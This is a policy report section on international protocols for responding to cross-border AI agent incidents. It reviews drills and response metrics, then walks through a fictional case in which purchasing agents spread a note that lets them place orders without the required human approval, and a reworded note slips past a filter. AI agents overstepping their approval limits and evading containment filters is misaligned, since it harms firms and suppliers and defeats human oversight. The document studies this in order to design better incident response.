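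Two months later a bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. The public inquiry found that earlier exercises had shown that one police duty officer would have far too much to do, and that the police had not fixed the problem. Fire crews took more than two hours to arrive. When an exercise finds a fault, somebody has to be responsible for fixing it and running the test again.

The Israeli-Jordanian earthquake exercise of November 2012 is a rare test of responders from two countries with a difficult relationship. *The Race to Save Lives* (Simon, Adini and colleagues, 2014) describes how two mixed teams of eight had 90 minutes to search a university campus in Beersheba for 22 students who played casualties. Both teams had radios and phones, and one could also use Facebook and Twitter.

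| Result | Team with social media | Team without |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties found | 21 of 22 (95.45%) | 19 of 22 (86.36%) |
| Average time to find each one | 27 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Last casualty found | 55 minutes | 62 minutes |

The difference in the number of casualties found is weak evidence. The teams differed by only two, and even if social media made no difference, the same team would have found both half the time. The difference in speed is statistically stronger, but the organisers posted hints about locations on the channels that only one team could read. The exercise therefore showed only that extra information helps searchers.

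It does show that Israelis and Jordanians could work in the same team under time pressure. But each team had its own incident commander and control centre, so it did not test a response without a commander. The participants had also met through a joint forum on emergency planning.

There is no clear public record of an exercise in 2025 or 2026 in which several governments practised containing the same agent incident. CISA ran two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents in 2024. In 2025 the network of AI institutes tested agents together across several languages, but they were practising how to evaluate models, not how to respond to an emergency. Tony Burke's *Securing Our Future*, an Australian ministerial statement, promises an expanded national exercise programme for cyber incidents, which could include a joint exercise on an agent incident.

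A joint drill should cover the parts that a discussion can't test. A provider could pause a real model for a test account, and a cloud host could copy and freeze a real machine. The organisers could remove the convenor halfway through, send a forged alert and have one member refuse a request. Every message needs a clear exercise label that software can also read. In January 2018 an emergency worker in Hawaii mistook a drill for a real attack and sent the whole state a missile warning, which officials took 38 minutes to correct.

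### Measuring performance

Members will argue about whether a drill went well unless they choose the measures beforehand. Below are proposed targets for an action alert, though each measure can be gamed.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Target | How a member could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to alert | A member of staff first suspects an incident | The first alert leaves | 1 hour | Recording the suspicion late |
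| Time to confirmed receipt | The alert leaves | A named person restates the request | 15 minutes | Confirming without reading |
| Time to first containment | The recipient confirms | The agent's activity measurably falls | 2 hours | Shutting down far more than necessary |
| Time to repair | A drill exposes a fault | A second test shows that it is gone | 90 days | Closing the fault on paper |

Averages can hide important failures. If 27 of 30 offices confirm within five minutes and three never answer, the median is still five minutes or less. Members should also record the slowest result and any harm containment caused to bystanders.

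None of these clocks starts if a member never reports. Investigators can estimate how many incidents are missing by comparing two lists compiled separately, a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose companies report 40 incidents in a year, affected parties and outside researchers find 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The companies have then reported 40% of the incidents that the others found. If they reported the same share of all incidents, there were about 100, of which 58 appear on at least one list.

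The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the lists are independent. Outsiders mostly notice conspicuous incidents, and companies are more likely to report those because they expect exposure, so the true share is probably below 40%. Even so, a fall from 40% to 20% over two years would be a warning that reporting had become too burdensome, or that companies no longer expected unreported incidents to be discovered.

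## One protocol run through a hypothetical incident

There are many ways to combine triggers, alerts, a convenor and containment rules into a working protocol, and nobody has settled on one. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked coordinated response playbooks third among AI security priorities for cost-effectiveness. The table shows one possible design.

| Step | Who acts | Rule | If that fails |
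|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | The responder that first suspects an incident | Within an hour, send an information alert if the probability is above about 0.3%, or an action alert if it is above about 4% | Another responder that sees signs of the incident sends the alert |
| Confirm | A named person at each receiving office | Restate the request within 15 minutes | The sender phones, tries the second contact, then the regional relays |
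| Convene | The sender of the first action alert, for eight hours | Organise calls, keep the record and the task list, give no orders | The next country on the list takes over |
| Save evidence | Whoever holds the machines or logs | Copy first, then stop the agent | Responders ask other parties for their logs |
| Contain | Whoever has legal power over the system | Act alone if the effects stay at home, give an hour's notice if others will feel them, and get consent to act on another state's systems | Other countries protect their own networks |
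| Investigate | Police, intelligence agencies and diplomats | Keep blame out of the containment calls and tag every source | Containment continues without an answer |
| Restart | Whoever ordered the pause | State what was tested and how many cases remain, and allow an hour for objections | Pause again |
| Close | The convenor proposes it | A week without new cases, then a review without blame | The incident stays open |

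### The case

In this fictional case, retailers and wholesalers in four countries, A to D, use purchasing agents that may compare offers and draft orders, but a human buyer must approve each order. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* uses a similar example of a limit that an agent could overstep. All the agents use the same model, from a provider in A. Firms in A, B and C rent the agents as a service that runs on a cloud host in B. Firms in D run a downloaded copy of the model on their own machines. The protocol has 30 members. D is not one of them and has no other arrangement with A, but its emergency team belongs to the same regional network as C's.

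The agents read files that suppliers share with them and add notes about stock and deliveries. During a real shortage, one agent writes a note that other agents take as permission to order without going through a buyer. They place orders and copy the note into more files. By the time anyone notices, ten agents in each country are acting on the note, and the number is doubling every six hours. The responders don't know that this was unplanned.

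The incident in the closest published exercise also had an innocent cause. Luo and Miailhe (2026) describe an exercise in which about forty people from governments, business and research, representing a dozen Asia-Pacific economies, talked through a disruption to shipping and trade in August 2026. Each AI system in the scenario did what its operator intended, but the interactions between the systems caused the disruption.

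### The first two hours

Times are in hours and minutes after the first sign.

| Time | Who acts, and on what authority | What they know | Message | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | A wholesaler in C stops its own payments | No buyer approved 14 of its orders | Call to C's responder | Whether this is fraud, theft or a fault |
| 0:50 | C's responder, under its national mandate | An unconnected firm has the same problem; the orders came from 12 machines in B | Action alert to B, information alert to the other 28 members, warning to D | Which model is involved; whether other countries have cases |
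| 1:05 | B's responder, using its powers over hosts in B | The contents of C's alert | Confirmation to C; request that the host copy the 12 machines and then pause them | What else the agents can reach |
| 1:50 | The host, under its contract with the agent service | Five machines are copied and paused, but the data on the other seven is gone | B's responder enters the loss in the record | Where those seven machines saved the note |
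| 2:10 | C's responder, as convenor | Two retailers in A report unapproved orders; the agent service has named the model | Action alert to A | How many agents are involved, and why |

At 0:50, C's responder estimates only a 20% chance of a cross-border agent incident, because a dishonest supplier or a bad software update shared by the two firms could also explain the evidence. But 20% is far above the 4% threshold, so the responder sends B an action alert.

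These times are ambitious, and most countries would probably be slower than the responders in this case. Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow* puts unauthorised financial transactions in its most urgent class, with 15 minutes to classify the incident and an hour to contain it. But it describes an organisation stopping its own agent, without needing to reach anyone abroad. After a roundtable of experts, The Future Society (2026) concluded that organisations detect incidents too late and that much response capacity exists only on paper.

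The evidence in B disappears because of an ordinary maintenance routine. When the host's staff mark the 12 machines as suspect, its software begins replacing them with clean ones and gets through seven before an engineer can switch it off. Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) advises making forensic copies before containment, and B's responder asked for that, but nobody had checked what the host's software does with a suspect machine. A drill on a real machine would have revealed the problem.

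C's responder needs the lost data because it listed the supplier files where the agents had saved the note. The provider's logs contain the text of the note but don't show which files the agents saved it in. Running the agents again might not reproduce the list.

### A pause, a silent responder and a false lead

| Time | Who acts, and on what authority | What they know | Message | Still unknown |
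|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3:30 | The provider searches its own logs at the request of A's responder | 45 agents in A, B and C have used the note | The count and the note's fingerprint, for the record | Cases in D; which files hold the note |
| 3:45 | A's responder, which has legal power over the provider | The number of agents is growing | Notice that the provider will pause all ordering for 24 hours | Whom the pause might harm |
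| 5:00 | The provider, on the instructions of A's responder | B's responder has objected that two hospitals order medicines through the agents | The pause begins; the hospitals may order if a person approves each purchase | Whether D has received the warning |
| 7:00 | D's responder, under D's law | The contents of C's warning | Confirmation to C; instructions to firms in D to stop their agents | How many agents in D use the note |
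| 8:50 | E, an unaffected member, becomes convenor because it is next on the list after skipping A and B | Everything in the record | New term number and time of the next call | Who wrote the first note |

By 4:00, B and C have confirmed A's notice, so the one-hour objection period ends at 5:00. At that point 71 agents are acting on the note. The pause stops the 53 in A, B and C, but the 18 in D continue.

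The provider's logs leave little doubt that the incident is real. Under the costs assumed earlier, A's responder could justify pausing the whole model, but it pauses only ordering because this stops the same purchases and lets customers keep using the model for everything else. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that responders may suspend entire systems unnecessarily when they cannot tell how far an AI incident reaches, but here the logs show which function is causing the harm.

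D's responder doesn't answer at first. The number C has on file rings in an office that is closed for a public holiday, and the second contact has changed jobs. One regional relay forwards the warning to the same unanswered number. Another has an analyst's mobile number, but the regional network has no 15-minute rule, and the relay's staff don't call the analyst until morning.

Nobody in A could have stopped the agents in D. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Halfway through, the organisers introduced an equally capable downloadable model, and the officials lost their leverage over the first developer. But D's responder still has authority over the firms that run the copies. The firms stop their agents by 11:00,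 when 36 are acting on the note.

D's responder acts without any agreement with A. C's responder passes on the note's fingerprint and a description of the unapproved orders. A's responder has cleared both for release because they reveal nothing about the provider's customers. Response teams already work together despite political disputes. Taiwan's emergency team, TWCERT/CC (2026), took part in a regional drill in August alongside teams from 17 other economies, including China. Tang (2026), Taiwan's former digital minister, wants such networks to cover AI incidents too, arguing that they need technical trust but not political alignment.

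The false lead appears while D is still silent. At 6:00, B's responder reports that most of the unapproved orders went to a trading company in D and that the company probably planted the note. Half an hour later, C's responder reports the same. Some officials in A want to block all traffic from D.

Suppose the chance that the company is guilty was 5% before any report, and that such a report is four times as likely if the company is guilty as if it is innocent. One report raises the chance to 17%, and two independent reports would raise it to 46%. But both reports carry the same source tag because one security firm told both responders, so they count as one report and the chance is 17%. The convenor refers the accusation to the diplomats and keeps trying to reach D.

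At 14:00, D's responder reports that the trading company had simply offered the lowest prices, and that its own purchasing agent had picked up the note too. If the other countries had cut D off at 6:30, they would have lost contact with the only office that could stop the agents there.

### The early restart

At 22:00, A's responder gives notice that the provider will restart ordering in A at 23:00 because pharmacies there are running short. The provider has added a filter that recognises the note, and 20 test runs have produced no unapproved orders. C's responder objects because it still doesn't know where the seven lost machines saved the note. It suggests letting only the pharmacies order, with a person approving each purchase.

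A's responder waits the extra hour and then uses its legal power to allow the restart at 24:00. It records its reasons and the remaining risk it accepts, in line with the recommended US practices summarised in National Law Review. But 20 clean runs are too few to prove much, and the filter matches only the note's original wording. Within an hour, six agents in A have picked up a reworded version.

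At 30:00, a supplier in C notices a new note in its file. C's responder sends A another action alert. The provider pauses ordering again at 31:00, when 12 agents are acting on the note. C's responder was right, but under the protocol it could not prevent the restart.

The provider extends the pause in B and C before it expires at 29:00. C's responder then tries to rebuild the lost list. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* names six kinds of evidence to collect:

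- the prompt and its context;
- the tools the agent could use;
- a log of its actions;
- a record of who gave it authority;
- a log of where its output went;
- a snapshot of its settings.

Most of the log showing where the output went is missing, so C's responder asks suppliers to check their own systems for changes to shared files. This takes longer than reading a saved disk, but it gives the responder records that the agents did not write.

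The search lasts until 50:00 because the suppliers are in several countries and many have no security staff. A large European cyber exercise in the energy sector showed a similar weakness, and ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2024* calls for more attention and resources for coordinating a single industry across borders.

The owners clean 64 files, and the provider completes 300 test runs without a failure. At 56:00 a small group of customers in A starts ordering again, followed by the rest of A and then by B and C. Before each stage, A's responder reports the number of new cases and allows time for objections. D's responder makes its own decision using test results that C passes on. By 96:00 all four countries have restarted.

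A week later, on day 12, E proposes closing the incident and nobody objects. The final entry uses the fields Eurasia Review proposes for comparing such incidents across borders: the agents' assignment, the boundary they crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. Gomez and colleagues judge whether harm can be reversed at four levels: containment, control, technical systems and society. Here, the agents are under control and the files are clean, but some small suppliers have made goods that nobody will pay for.

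It is still unclear who should compensate those suppliers and which agent wrote the first note. That agent's machine may have been among the seven that the host replaced. The review should follow within one or two weeks, as the Coalition for Secure AI recommends, and ideally start with the host's replacement routine.

### A higher alert threshold

Suppose members may send alerts only when the probability is above 50%. C's responder sends no alert at 20%, and C's analysts need until 8:50 to identify the model and hear of cases abroad. If every later step is delayed by eight hours, the pause begins at 13:00. By then 135 agents in A, B and C are acting on the note, instead of 53. Firms in D stop their agents at 19:00, when 90 are acting on the note, instead of 36.

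The higher threshold does prevent false alarms. Of five alerts that each have a 20% chance of being true, four will on average be false. Under the earlier figures, waiting avoids 4 units of harm from false alerts, while the one true alert could have prevented 50. Waiting is therefore better only if the delay reduces the harm the true alert could prevent by less than 8%, which is unlikely when the number of agents grows two and a half times in those eight hours.

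Gomez and colleagues' eight gates could cause a similar delay if members used them as the only trigger for an action alert. Each unapproved order does little damage, so the result would probably be "alert" at first, not "escalate". Assessing the orders together could show more serious harm, but only after somebody knows they share a cause.

Even a badly chosen threshold has some value. Shamir and colleagues found that officials without agreed thresholds spent their time debating what they were facing instead of responding.

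### A hub in place of several routes

If one office relays every alert, there is a 10% chance that it fails to pass on C's alert in the first hour. In the other 90% of cases, A and B receive it about as quickly as before. The office's staff would also see both reports about the trading company and could check at once whether they came from the same source.

The effect on D depends on who runs the hub. If A and its allies run it, D has no connection to it and might first hear of the incident from journalists at, say, 30:00. By then, 320 agents in D would be acting on the note. They would keep adding it to files that firms in A, B and C also use, so a restart in those countries would fail again. If a UN body runs the hub and D takes part, D's responder could confirm the alert at about 1:05. Firms in D might then stop their agents by 5:00, when 18 would be acting on the note. A hub that includes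 D would work better than the informal route through C, at least when the hub's staff answer.

The hub's staff would read every alert, including those C would prefer to send only to B. An intruder at the hub could learn about every incident its members report.

### Consent for every measure

Suppose every affected country must agree to each measure, including domestic ones. B and C agree to the pause by 5:00, but D does not answer until 7:00, and A's request then has to go through the foreign ministries. If D's government consents at 19:00, about 270 agents in A, B and C are active when the pause begins, five times as many as in the original run. Shamir and colleagues' exercises also suggest that such delays can occur, since the international negotiations in them were too slow to help during the crisis.

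Yet a consent rule might have prevented two of the mistakes. C would have refused the early restart. B's responder would have needed C's agreement before anyone touched the machines, and somebody might then have asked about the replacement routine.

A better rule would therefore let members stop agents quickly but require agreement to destroy evidence or lift a measure that protects others. For example, Country A could promise in advance, perhaps as part of an if-then plan, to delay a restart while an affected country objects, except for purchases that protect lives. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in an AI-crisis exercise also wanted a detailed response plan before the crisis began.

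### No alert until someone knows who is responsible

Under this rule, C's responder would never send the alert, because responsibility is still unsettled on day 12. The provider might still discover the problem from customer complaints, but if that took a full day, 480 agents would be active in A, B and C, nine times as many as in the original run.

Officials under pressure to send something might also settle for the best theory available. At 6:30 that theory was that the trading company in D was responsible, so the first message D received could have been a false accusation.

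The exercises give good reason to expect this delay. In Luo and Miailhe's account, participants' concern and estimates of economic damage rose sharply from the second of three rounds, but their understanding of the cause stayed poor until late in the exercise. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games in which players struggled to decide who was responsible soon enough for the answer to be useful.

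### What each choice gains and loses

The agent counts are for the moment when the provider pauses ordering or, in D, when firms stop their agents.

| Design | Speed | False alarms | Secrecy | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original protocol | 53 agents in A, B and C; 36 in D | Four false alerts for each true one when confidence is 20% | All members hear of C's problem within an hour | Each state keeps its powers, including A's power to restart too early |
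| Alert only above 50% | 135 agents in A, B and C; 90 in D | At most one false alert for each true one | Fewer countries hear of problems that turn out to be local | No change |
| One hub | Usually 53 agents in A, B and C; 18 or 320 in D | Staff can spot duplicate reports | The hub's staff see everything | Whoever runs the hub can leave a country out |
| Consent for every measure | 270 agents in A, B and C; 36 in D, which is not bound | As many false alerts, but fewer unnecessary measures | Governments must reveal more to win agreement | Each state gains a veto but loses its freedom to act at home |
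| Responsibility first | 480 agents in A, B and C if the provider notices after a day | Hardly any alerts, but a greater risk of false accusations | Strongest, until the damage becomes public | No requests from abroad, but no warning either |

All these numbers depend on the assumed doubling time of six hours. If the number of agents doubled only once a day, waiting 14 hours for consent would raise the total by half instead of multiplying it by five. If it doubled every hour, even the original protocol would be too slow, with 960 agents active in A, B and C when the pause began. At that speed, an automatic limit on what each agent can spend would protect firms better.
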